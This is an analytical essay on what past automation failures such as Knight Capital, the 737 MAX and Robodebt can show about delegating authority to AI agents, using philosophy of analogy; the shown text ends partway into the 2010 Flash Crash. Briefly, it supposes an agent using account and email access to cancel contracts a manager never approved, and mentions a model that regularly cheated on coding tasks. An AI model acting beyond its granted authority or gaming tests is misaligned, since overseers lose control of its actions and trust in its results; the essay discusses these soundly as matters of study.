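# What Earlier Automation Can and Cannot Show About Delegating Authority to AI

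## Which older cases are cited, and what are they meant to show?

Institutions have let machines make decisions for decades. Stockbrokers let software send orders to exchanges, aircraft makers let it move control surfaces in flight, and governments let it calculate what citizens owe. Companies and public bodies are now giving comparable powers to artificial intelligence (AI), and people who disagree about how far this should go often argue from earlier automation. The cases they cite are mostly failures, partly because failures lead to investigations, and investigators publish what the software did and who allowed it. Three of the best known are the runaway trading at the US broker Knight Capital in 2012, the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in 2018 and 2019, and Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments.

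All three cases involve delegated authority, meaning that a person or institution has given a system the power to make or carry out decisions. The important question is how much the system can do without a person's approval, and even a very simple program can do a great deal. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, treats delegation as the assignment of responsibility and authority, with accountability for the outcome, and normally presumes a task more complex than a subroutine would handle. Knight's software would hardly qualify by that standard, but it could still commit the firm to billions of dollars' worth of shares.

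### Knight Capital

Knight Capital Americas handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares in 2011 and 2012. The official account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, settled its case against the firm. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

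The system at fault was an automated, high-speed order router called SMARS. It received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's trading platform, such as a customer's order to buy a certain number of shares. Depending on how many shares were available in the market, it then sent one or more smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues until it had filled the parent order. SMARS accounted for one per cent or more of all trading in listed US shares.

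The SEC explains only in general terms how the router came to have this power. It says market participants had come to rely on computers to route and execute orders because computers were faster and in some respects cheaper. Knight had checks against erroneous orders, but most of them applied before an order reached SMARS. The router was the last step before the market, and the SEC found no adequate check on the orders it sent out.

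The code that did the damage was a function of the router called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on the servers, where other software could still call it. Power Peg relied on a counter that added up the shares already bought or sold and stopped it once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter earlier in the router's sequence of operations and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it. In July 2012 the firm was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copying the new code to the eight SMARS servers missed one.

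On 1 August 2012, the same flag had one effect on seven servers and a different effect on the eighth. Suppose a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router sent out child orders for 100 at a time. With the counter in place, the router would stop after ten child orders were filled. Without it, the eighth server could not detect that the customer already had the shares, so it kept sending orders.

That server received 212 small parent orders. In about 45 minutes the router turned them into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of others it had not meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) recounted that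 the losses nearly bankrupted the firm. The error also harmed people outside Knight. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than ten per cent, so other people bought and sold at distorted prices, some to their loss and some to their gain.

Knight had decided that its router should trade. The router still contained old code called Power Peg, and nobody at the firm decided in 2012 that this code should trade.

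### Boeing 737 MAX

The software in the Boeing case was the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. Its critical input was the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle is too steep, the wing loses lift. The aircraft had two sensors to measure it, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one. When the reading was too high in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It could do this repeatedly for as long as the high reading lasted, even after the pilots had trimmed the nose back up.

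MCAS got this power because of a design problem. The MAX, which entered service in 2017, was a new version of a 1960s airliner. Its larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles. Boeing wanted the MAX to fly enough like the previous model that pilots would not need simulator training, and it used MCAS to offset the change in handling. Boeing first intended the software for a narrow set of high-speed manoeuvres, but during development it extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser further. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified the aircraft, and Boeing's manuals for flight crews did not describe MCAS.

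On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights a false reading from one sensor set off MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots could not recover.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was a scheme run by Australia's Department of Human Services, whose Centrelink service paid social security benefits. A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to demand evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. The Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

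The system compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office for each worker with the income that the same person had declared to the department each fortnight while on benefit. The employer's figure usually came with a period of employment, which could be as vague as the whole financial year. Where the two figures differed, the system prompted the person to explain online. If the person did not answer, could not explain the gap, or confirmed the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the fortnights of the period and raised a debt for each fortnight in which the result was too high for the benefit paid. The department could then deduct the money from current benefits, send debt collectors or seize a tax refund, and it added a penalty of 10 per cent.

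The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an Australian investigation of six people whom the royal commission had referred to it, sets out the arithmetic for a full year. The calculation divides a person's annual income by 26 and assigns the result to every fortnight. Where that average exceeds the income the person reported for a fortnight, the calculation treats the difference as income that the person probably failed to report.

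Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights of the year and nothing in the other 13, for a total of A$26,000. She claims benefit only while she is out of work, and she truthfully reports an income of zero. *Y*/26 is A$1,000, so the calculation shows A$1,000 of unreported income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, or A$13,000 altogether, even though all 13 reports were true.

The size of the debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose, using round numbers rather than the real rates, that a person can earn A$100 a fortnight before the benefit starts to fall, and that it then falls by 50 cents for each further dollar. The alleged overpayment is half of A$900, or A$450 a fortnight, for a total of A$5,850 over the 13 fortnights. With the penalty, she faces a demand for A$6,435, although she owes nothing.

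Every figure in this calculation was correct, but an annual total of A$26,000 fits both her pattern of work and that of somebody who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and the average is accurate only for the second person. The difference mattered under Australian law because the Social Security Act 1991 tied entitlement to the income of the actual fortnight, so that people would get help when they had little or nothing coming in. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, written for The Conversation by an expert who reported to the royal commission, points out that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. A student who works through a long vacation and then studies on benefit looks, on the annual figures, like someone with a steady part-time job.

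The department already used data-matching and averaging before 2015. According to the royal commission's overview, it had for years compared tax records with people's declarations and selected about 20,000 files a year with the largest gaps and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer then read the file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to give details. Officers used averages only in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement. Under Robodebt the average became the default, and people had to produce evidence to replace it, sometimes payslips from five years before. The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017) quotes the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, as finding that the online system had "effectively shifted complex fact finding and data entry functions" to individuals.

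The system was supposed to raise a debt by averaging only when a person had not supplied better information, but this was usually the case. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people contacted the department. Some had moved house since the years in question, and others did not understand what the department wanted. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

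Officials put the idea to two ministers in February 2015, as part of a package that the government later expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, had warned a few months earlier that averaging might not be lawful, and the February paper said that the plan would need new legislation. By March, the proposal for Cabinet did not mention averaging and said that no legislation was needed. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official at the Department of Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the submission.

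Automation then made it easy to apply the bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people. The department planned to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken officers more than four decades at their earlier rate of 20,000 files a year. After the full launch in September 2016, it sent out 20,000 notifications a week. But software was not the only cause of the error, since the rule came from officials. In 2015 the department had run a version of the scheme in which staff did the work by hand, and they too relied on the employers' figures to raise a debt when a person did not respond.

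The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) put the debts that the government unlawfully claimed from about 433,000 people at no less than A$1.763 billion. The government recovered about A$751 million of this from some 381,000 of them. These sums do not measure all the harm. The royal commission described families who received a demand at Christmas, people who first heard of a debt from a collector, and press reports of a young man's suicide. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so people could not easily see what they would have to disprove.

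The government admitted in court that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated this way. It had given a computer system a power that the government itself did not have.

### Two arguments from the same record

People often compare AI to order routers, flight control software and benefit calculators, though these are very different from the AI now being debated. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes Raymond Sun, a lawyer at Herbert Smith Freehills, who called Robodebt "not technically an AI system" but thought the royal commission's recommendations on automation might be relevant to AI regulation.

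Much of the present argument concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and act through software tools over many steps. They are usually built on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text of its own. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) describes agents that interpret many kinds of data, reason about objectives, propose actions and use external tools in sequence. Knight's router handled one stage of a trade, after somebody else had decided what to buy. Such an agent could take part in the whole sequence, from reading the news to choosing and placing the trade.

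One reassuring argument from the older cases is that society has automated critical work before, and when some of the systems failed badly, investigators found out why, and regulators and firms changed what they did. By this reasoning, AI is more automation, so people will learn to manage its failures too. Gong's history of finance gives some support to the view that AI continues earlier automation, since it places AI agents in a third generation of financial automation, after rule-based trading algorithms and machine learning. Gong also expects agents to work mostly under human supervision and within set limits in the near term.

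The investigations do contain lessons that support this argument. The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring a simple double-check of the new code could have prevented Knight's loss. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that people affected by automated decisions should have a clear way to seek review and that independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. Australia has acted on some of them. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, those on the budget process and on agencies' dealings with the Ombudsman were in force by 2026.

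But it matters who learns and how soon. The SEC had adopted a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of automated market access in November 2010, almost two years before Knight's failure, so in a sense the regulator had already learned a lesson that Knight had not. In October 2011 one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to generate live quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not broadly consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC faulted it for changes designed only to stop "the exact problem at hand from recurring". Ten months later a different system failed in a different way. The second 737 MAX crash came less than five months after the first, while airlines were still flying the aircraft. People who cite these cases as proof that society learns are relying on a slow and uneven process,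 and their argument requires it to work at least as well for AI.

The opposite argument, based on what happened before the harm, is that authority passed to machines before anyone decided it should, and that the same will happen with AI. Power Peg traded because Knight had left it in a system with market access. MCAS began as a correction for unusual manoeuvres and expanded during development until it could bring down an airliner. Under Robodebt, a method that officers had used sparingly became the default for hundreds of thousands of people.

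That claim is slightly too strong, because people made decisions at every stage. Knight connected its router to the exchanges, Boeing's engineers widened the scope of MCAS, and the officials who designed Robodebt knew that it used averaging. The cases support a narrower and perhaps more troubling claim, that the people entitled to decide or object did not know what they were accepting. Knight's staff thought the old code was gone. Airlines bought an aircraft, and pilots flew it, without a description of MCAS in the crew manuals. Cabinet ministers approved a proposal that left out its central method.

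This could easily happen again with AI agents. Tomašev and colleagues note that when someone delegates a task in broad terms, the recipient may have to break it down into further tasks. A manager who tells an agent to reduce a company's shipping costs has approved a goal. The agent may then use its access to the company's accounts and email to cancel a contract or change a supplier, steps the manager may never have considered.

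Another part of the argument is that an institution may become dependent on a system, meaning that it can no longer do a task acceptably without it. Once the system does the work, staff leave or lose practice, and other processes come to rely on the machine's speed. A mistaken grant of authority is then hard to take back. The three cases offer limited evidence of this. Knight probably did depend on automated routing, since a firm with a tenth of US share trading could hardly route its orders by hand. The Australian department had reviewed files by hand for years and could have carried on, but it could not have reviewed 866,857 of them that way. Because the government's budget already included the expected savings, the budget depended on the software before the department's ordinary work did.

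The two arguments are compatible, because a government can hand over power carelessly and then learn from the disaster. Robodebt fits that description fairly well. The disagreement is about whether people will still be able to correct AI's failures, and whether an agent that plans its own steps is enough like an order router or a benefit calculator for the older cases to support either argument.

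## When does an old case support a conclusion about a new one?

Someone who cites Robodebt in a debate about AI is arguing by analogy, from a case that people know well (the source case) to one that they know less well (the target case). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the usual form of such an argument:

1. The source is similar to the target in certain known respects.
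2. The source has some further feature.
3. Therefore the target also has that feature, or one like it.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have living creatures because, like the Earth, they orbit the Sun, receive its light and turn on their axes, and several have moons. He was right about these similarities, but nobody has yet found life on another planet.

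Suppose a government lets an AI agent decide benefit claims. The agent reads each application, looks up tax and employment records, writes to the claimant if something is missing, and then grants or refuses the payment. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities between two cases the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. Here the positive analogy includes the effect that both Robodebt and the agent have on many people's incomes, and the fact that both act for a department with too few staff to read every file. The negative analogy includes how they reach decisions, since Robodebt applied a written formula and the agent uses a language model. Philosophers also speak of a neutral analogy, which covers whatever is true of the old case but unknown of the new one. For example, many people did not answer Robodebt's letters, and nobody yet knows whether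 they would answer the agent's. The conclusion of an argument by analogy always starts in the neutral analogy, and the person making the argument tries to show that it belongs in the positive one.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse added a distinction that matters more than any of these labels, between relations across cases and relations within one case. She drew up analogies as tables with a column for each case. The rows show similarities and differences between the cases, while each column shows how the facts of one case are connected, and in particular which of them caused which. For example, both departments handle huge numbers of claims, which is a relation across the columns. The Australian department stopped having officers read claims because there were more than they could read, which is a relation within one column.

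### Why counting similarities fails

The simplest way to judge an analogy is to count similarities and differences. Textbooks often advise that each similarity strengthens an analogy and each difference weakens it. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine out of ten known properties, and we know both things fairly well, there is a probability of 0.9 that the second will share any other property of the first.

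But there is no fixed list of properties to count. Robodebt and the AI agent both run on computers, which could count as one similarity or as several (both use electricity, store records, and send messages over a network). People can always list more similarities or differences to make the cases look more or less alike, so Mill's ratio would depend on how many of each they listed.

Counting similarities also gives weight to ones that have nothing to do with the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein showed this in 1964 by comparing swans with line segments. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical structure as the relation "is congruent with" (has the same length as) among line segments. Every swan has the same colour as itself. If one swan matches another, the second matches the first, and if the second also matches a third, so does the first. The same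 is true of segments and their lengths. Swans of the same colour commonly gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so. Swans gather because of their habits as birds, which the logic of "same colour" does not explain. In the abstract of *Models, Analogies, and Theories*, Achinstein accepted that similarity of form often has some relevance to an analogy, but less than its proponents claimed.

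The conclusion about line segments should get no support, but a rule based on counting similarities would have to give it at least a little, because the rule treats each of the several similarities as a point in favour.

Not knowing whether a feature is relevant also weakens the argument. Keynes argued in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that after we set aside the features we know to be irrelevant, there are usually some left whose relevance is in doubt, and that the more these cover, the weaker the argument becomes. He did dismiss differences that were only of time or place. By this reasoning, it doesn't matter in itself that Robodebt happened in Australia or that it began in 2015. Something that came with the place or the date would matter, such as a law that another country lacks or a technology that did not exist at the time.

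### What caused the feature in the old case?

Hesse addressed the problem of relevance by requiring a causal connection. Under her causal condition, the feature that the argument carries over to the new case must be causally connected to the known similarities in the old one, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case. She added a no-essential-difference condition, under which the essential properties and causes in the old case must not be among the known differences between the two. For example, scientists in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries treated heat as a fluid because it flows from hotter places to colder ones. Conservation is central to the theory of fluids, but James Joule and others showed that heat can turn into mechanical work and back, which means that heat is not conserved. The analogy therefore failed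 Hesse's second condition, even though other similarities remained.

Courts reason in much the same way. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill because there was a dead snail in her ginger beer. The judges reasoned that the maker could foresee harm from carelessness and that the consumer had no chance to examine the contents. A later court extended the ruling to an engineering firm whose negligent repair made a lift collapse. But when a defective crane injured a workman, the court refused to extend it, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. The outcomes differed because the duty in *Donoghue* depended on the injured person having no chance to inspect what hurt them, not because a lift is more like a bottle of ginger beer than a crane is.

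Both of Hesse's conditions are a little too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its sulphurous smell, and suggested that metal points would attract lightning as they attracted the fluid. He knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and the attraction to points, but his argument was still good. Whether a property is essential depends on the conclusion. A square has the largest area of any rectangle with a given perimeter, and a mathematician may reasonably guess from this that a cube has the largest volume of any box with a given surface area, although flat and solid figures differ in many ways that are essential for other purposes.

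The philosopher Paul Bartha revised Hesse's account to deal with such cases. In *Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020), he restates two conditions that a good analogy must meet. First, there must be a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the feature that the argument carries over. This connection may be a cause, a proof, an explanation or a statistical pattern. Second, there must be no known obstacle to the same connection holding in the target, where an obstacle is a difference that removes something the connection depended on. Bartha imagines an advocate presenting the argument to a moderately sceptical critic, who is entitled to ask how the connection worked in the old case and whether anything in the new one would interrupt it.

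Analogies in arguments about automation nearly always rely on a causal link, so below, "relevant difference" means a difference that breaks that link. Other differences may be large without affecting the argument.

Bartha was replying to John Norton, who doubts that any such general scheme can work. Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* treats every successful analogy as depending on some local fact that covers both cases. Galileo saw points of light on the Moon that appeared ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, grew, and then joined it. He compared them to mountain tops on Earth, which catch the sun before the plains do. Norton points out that Galileo could equally have compared the Moon to a head turning in a room with one lantern, where the light catches the tip of the nose first. The resemblance to the Earth was convenient, but the inference depended on the fact that straight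 rays of light cast shadows on the Moon as they do everywhere else. Anyone who doubted the inference would have had to investigate that fact.

Norton's best evidence comes from engineering. The Reynolds analogy relates the friction of a gas moving through a pipe to the heat it loses to the walls. Engineers write it as *f*/8 = *St*, where *f* measures friction and *St* measures heat transfer. Friction is easy to measure but heat transfer is hard, so where the equation holds, engineers can use it to calculate heat transfer from friction. They tested where it holds by taking measurements rather than by judging how much friction resembles heat, and found that it is a fairly poor approximation for gases in turbulent flow and fails for liquids.

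Bartha agrees that no universal rule exists, but he objects that Norton's account only suits cases in which somebody already knows the common fact. People often use an analogy because they are still looking for that fact. His objection seems right for AI, because nobody has a law of bureaucratic behaviour that covers both Robodebt and a benefits agency in 2030. Bartha's two conditions at least help a critic decide what to investigate, but only evidence from Australia can show whether officials there stopped checking because of their workload or for some other reason.

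### Worth taking seriously, or probable?

People who call a conclusion plausible may mean that it is worth taking seriously enough to investigate before dismissing it, or that it has a certain probability, perhaps a high one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises keeping the two meanings separate because there is no reliable way to translate one into the other.

Franklin's list ended with a call for an experiment. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S. He had seen this effect before only with morphine, which meperidine resembled chemically, so he guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it did. In both cases the analogy picked one possibility out of a great many to test, and the result of the test gave people reason to believe it.

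A single source case such as Robodebt can likewise give a benefits agency that uses AI a good reason to find out whether its staff still read the files. It cannot show how likely they are to stop, because that would take a count of automated schemes in which checking lapsed and of those in which it did not, and the well-known cases are well known because they went wrong. Much of the bad temper in these debates seems to come from people offering an analogy as a reason to investigate and opponents hearing it as a forecast, though the reverse also happens.

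### Two conclusions from Robodebt

People might draw two conclusions from Robodebt about the imagined benefits agent. One is that officials will stop checking its decisions. The other is that if something goes wrong, people can find the fault by reading the rule. The difference between the two cases is the same for both conclusions. Robodebt raised its disputed debts using the averaging rule, which officials had written down. The agent's decisions come from a language model, whose behaviour depends on a vast number of numerical settings that were adjusted by training and not written by any official.

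| | "Officials will stop checking" | "People can find the fault by reading the rule" |
|---|---|---|
| What was true of Robodebt | Officers no longer read each file before the department raised a debt | Anyone who read the averaging rule next to the Social Security Act could see that they did not fit |
| What made it true | The department wanted far more reviews than its officers could do, and it wanted savings | One written rule produced all of the averaged debts |
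| Is the same cause present with the AI agent? | Yes, if the agency uses it to handle more claims with fewer staff | No, if the model itself makes the decision |
| What the difference does | It leaves workload and budget as they were | It removes the rule that people were supposed to read |
| What becomes of the conclusion | It stands, as something worth taking seriously | It loses its support |

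The conclusion about checking still applies to AI because it depends on the officers' workload, not on how the software worked. Any system that processed as many cases as the Australian department planned to pursue would have produced more decisions than its officers could check, whether it used a formula or a language model. The conclusion would not apply if the law required an officer to decide every refusal and parliament paid for enough officers to do so. An AI agent might make such strange mistakes that officials would want to check it more carefully than they ever checked a formula, but they would still need enough time to do it.

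The designers of Australia's Robodebt scheme removed the officer's review from the process and asked recipients to do the work instead. Officers did not grow lazy or come to trust the computer too much. Robodebt is therefore evidence that an agency may remove its officials' checks when it designs a system, but poor evidence that officials who are still supposed to check will gradually lose interest. An argument for that second claim would need a different case, which other automation may well provide.

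The conclusion about finding the fault does not carry over to an AI agent, because it depended on the written rule. The same arithmetic produced every averaged debt, so a lawyer who understood one understood them all, without having to run the program. Reading the instructions that officials gave an AI agent shows what they asked for, but the agent may do something different with a particular student's payslips.

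When an analogy fails in this way, it no longer supports its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true for another reason. For example, investigators might find a fault in the agent by giving it thousands of invented claims with known answers and looking for a pattern in its mistakes. The difference also depends on how the agency builds the system. If the agent only collects documents and passes the figures to an ordinary benefit calculator, an error in the calculator is as easy to read as before. A column headed "AI" would hide this, which is a reason for naming the system and the task before asking whether the old case applies.

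### "If even a simple system escaped correction"

Some people draw a stronger conclusion from the same difference. They argue that if even a simple system like Robodebt escaped correction for years, a complex one certainly will. Logicians call this an argument *a fortiori*, Latin for "from the stronger". It relies on one case being more difficult than the other. For example, we can infer that a bridge that holds a lorry will hold a bicycle because a bicycle is much lighter.

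The search for life on Mars offers a good scientific example. Microbes live in the frozen lakes of Antarctica, and in 1993 the planetary scientist Christopher McKay used this to suggest that simple life might exist, or have existed, on Mars. Mars today is very cold, like Antarctica. Mars 3.5 billion years ago was probably warmer and so less like Antarctica, yet the case for life there is better. The Antarctic microbes live where they do in spite of the cold, so a warmer place should suit them better.

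The argument from Robodebt has the same structure. Robodebt's simple rule should have made its error easier to correct, yet the error lasted for years, and an AI agent lacks that advantage. The argument holds only if everything else that affects correction is at least as bad in the new case, or if any improvement is too small to make up for the loss of simplicity. That condition is easy to accept for the bridge, because only weight matters much and a bicycle weighs less than a lorry. But many things affect whether a government department corrects an error, and they need not all change in the same direction.

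The history of Robodebt casts some doubt on the premise. The error survived the lawyers' early warning because neither the Cabinet proposal nor the debt notices explained the averaging, not because the rule was complex. Hardly anyone with power was taking advantage of the rule's simplicity, so a more complex rule might not have made the early years much worse. Simplicity probably mattered more at the end, when the government admitted that it had no legal basis for such debts and the same flaw invalidated hundreds of thousands of them together. If an AI agent made different mistakes about different people, a court would have no single flaw of that kind to rule on, and lawyers might have to argue the cases in much smaller groups.

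Some differences could make the benefits agent easier to correct than Robodebt was. The people who introduce the agent can know how Robodebt failed. If Australia's later reforms let claimants demand a review and outside experts test the system, the agent might be corrected sooner even if it is harder to understand. The *a fortiori* argument therefore gives a reason for concern about complex systems, but its premise falls well short of justifying "certainly will".

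Older automated systems were simple enough for investigators to read the rules they followed, which helped people correct them. AI lacks that simplicity, which weakens the argument that people will correct AI because they eventually corrected the older systems. Anyone making that argument needs to show either that investigators would have succeeded without a rule to read, or that they will have something just as useful for AI.

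### Should people argue from analogies to AI at all?

Some critics would rather give up most analogies in debates about AI risk, because they think people choose them for their vivid images and then treat those images as evidence. They object, for example, that comparing training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which can maul people once it grows up, gives no reason to think AI is more like a chimpanzee than a golden retriever. In their view, an analogy can explain an unfamiliar idea or show that a bad outcome is possible, but it gives no reason to think the outcome is likely. Showing that it is likely would require collecting all the relevant cases, including the dull ones, or arguing directly from how AI systems work.

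The objection is very effective against the chimpanzee comparison. Nobody who uses it explains what makes chimpanzees dangerous or shows that the same cause is at work in AI, so it meets neither of Bartha's conditions. The objection is less effective against Robodebt, because a public inquiry has established a good deal about its causes. The proposed alternative is also harder than it sounds, because nobody has a detailed, tested model of AI systems that do not yet exist. Extending current trends still relies on a known case, since it assumes that the future will resemble the recent past.

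Other researchers have found uses for an analogy between cases that are not much alike. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons for AI in the history of nuclear technology. These researchers knew well how AI differs: it is software, private companies lead its development, it advances very quickly, and it has uses in nearly every part of the economy. Hatz found that they still used the comparison for three purposes that do not require a close resemblance.

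Theories of nuclear deterrence gave some researchers a vocabulary for describing how rival powers might threaten each other's AI infrastructure, and for saying where the nuclear logic stops applying. Nuclear history also widened the range of proposals people were willing to discuss, since governments in the 1940s had seriously considered putting all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The failure of that idea provided a warning. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for such a body, in one reading because it seemed designed to keep the United States ahead, and a researcher in Hatz's review infers that rivals will also distrust an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

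Only the vocabulary and the wider range of proposals don't depend on a causal link. The warning about rivals depends on governments' distrust of agreements that would leave them permanently behind. That distrust carries over to AI because governments would feel it whether the technology was uranium or software. The analogy is much weaker when the causal link depends on the technology itself. Many proposals call for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check on nuclear material, and critics reply that software is far harder to track. Some researchers have therefore turned to the advanced chips that AI companies use to train their models, since chips are physical objects and only a few firms make them. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and once somebody releases a trained model, others can copy it, which has no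 nuclear parallel.

Hatz also cites a 2024 study by Vermeer, of the research organisation RAND, on historical analogues for AI. She cites it for the contrast between private control of AI and early state control of nuclear technology, and for a warning against overstating what history can show.

### "But AI is different"

The opposite mistake is to reject every comparison. *But AI is Different*, a 2026 essay in the AI Policy Takes newsletter, accuses people who fear advanced AI of doing this. When somebody points out that societies have controlled unwilling populations for thousands of years, they answer that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) would be more powerful and more alien than any human population. When told that AI progress depends on building data centres, they answer that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way round any shortage of them. The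 essay calls this reasoning "self-sealing" because a believer can always imagine a future system so different that the historical evidence does not apply, and no observation can prove the believer wrong about a system that does not exist.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar charge against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. The post calls their central argument "functionally unfalsifiable". It also lists the evidence they offer, including a model that regularly cheated on coding tasks, so they plainly think some observations support their argument. It is harder to say which observations they would accept as evidence against it.

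One commenter on *But AI is Different*, who identified itself as an autonomous AI agent called Luci, objected that the argument works in both directions. If nobody can confidently say that an unprecedented system falls outside every known class of cases, then nobody can confidently put it in one either, and "AI is the same" needs as much defence as "AI is different". This is a fair point, but it leaves everything uncertain and doesn't help us decide which comparisons are better.

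Another commenter gave a more useful reason for treating AI as an exception. The commenter argued that there is a much clearer mechanism by which AI could take over human intellectual work than there ever was for electricity, television, the internet or the telephone. Television, for example, had no means of writing a legal brief. The commenter therefore thought that the failure of those technologies to automate all intellectual work was not very persuasive evidence that AI will also fail to do so. Naming a mechanism can justify an exception because other people can then examine it, ask how far it goes and look for evidence that it is absent.

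The same standard applies when someone claims that AI will follow the usual pattern. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology, partly because its effects will spread gradually. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier inventions, because a slow change can still be a new kind of change. That reasoning is sound, but calling the change "a new kind" is as vague as calling it "different" unless someone also says what is new and which conclusion it affects.

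The difference between a written rule and a trained model is a better objection than "a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way round it." It concerns systems that exist, so an engineer can open the agent and check whether it contains a readable benefit rule. It also defeats only the conclusion about finding the fault, and leaves the one about checking intact. The objection about a sufficiently intelligent system could be raised against any conclusion.

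## Were the older systems as predictable and open to inspection as people say?

People who contrast AI with older automation usually treat as one thing four properties that a system can have separately. They say the older systems followed fixed rules, so everyone knew what they would do and could find out afterwards what had gone wrong.

A system is deterministic if the same input and internal state always produce the same output. It is predictable if people can say in advance what it will do in the conditions it will meet. It has a written specification if someone has written down what it should do in enough detail for others to check the code against it. It is auditable if an outsider with access can establish why it produced a given result.

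Knight's router was deterministic but not predictable. Given the same orders, the same flag and the same market, the eighth server would have done the same thing again, but nobody at Knight foresaw it because nobody remembered what the flag would switch on. Better records would have solved that problem, but some deterministic systems are hard to predict even when their rules are fully known. One example starts with a number *x* between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4*x*(1 − *x*). The arithmetic is easy, and the same starting number always gives the same series. But if one person starts from 0.3 and another from 0.300001, the gap between their results roughly doubles at each step on average, and after about twenty steps the two series no longer resemble each other. To predict such a system, people need to know its input more exactly than they usually can.

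A system can also be predictable without a specification. An accountant may build a payroll spreadsheet over fifteen years and never write down how it works, yet the office knows what it will produce each month. And a specification does not guarantee that anyone can explain a result. Engineers build a lottery's random number generator to a strict specification, but nobody can explain why it picked a particular number.

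### A market full of fixed programs

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about twenty minutes. The Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, and no news that day could explain so fast and brief a fall. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) report in *The Flash Crash* that shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46 p.m., one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50, while Apple's shares briefly traded for almost $100,000 each.

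The staffs of two regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, wrote the official explanation. Their *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) concentrated on the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which the press later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth over $4 billion. The program followed a simple rule of targeting 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.

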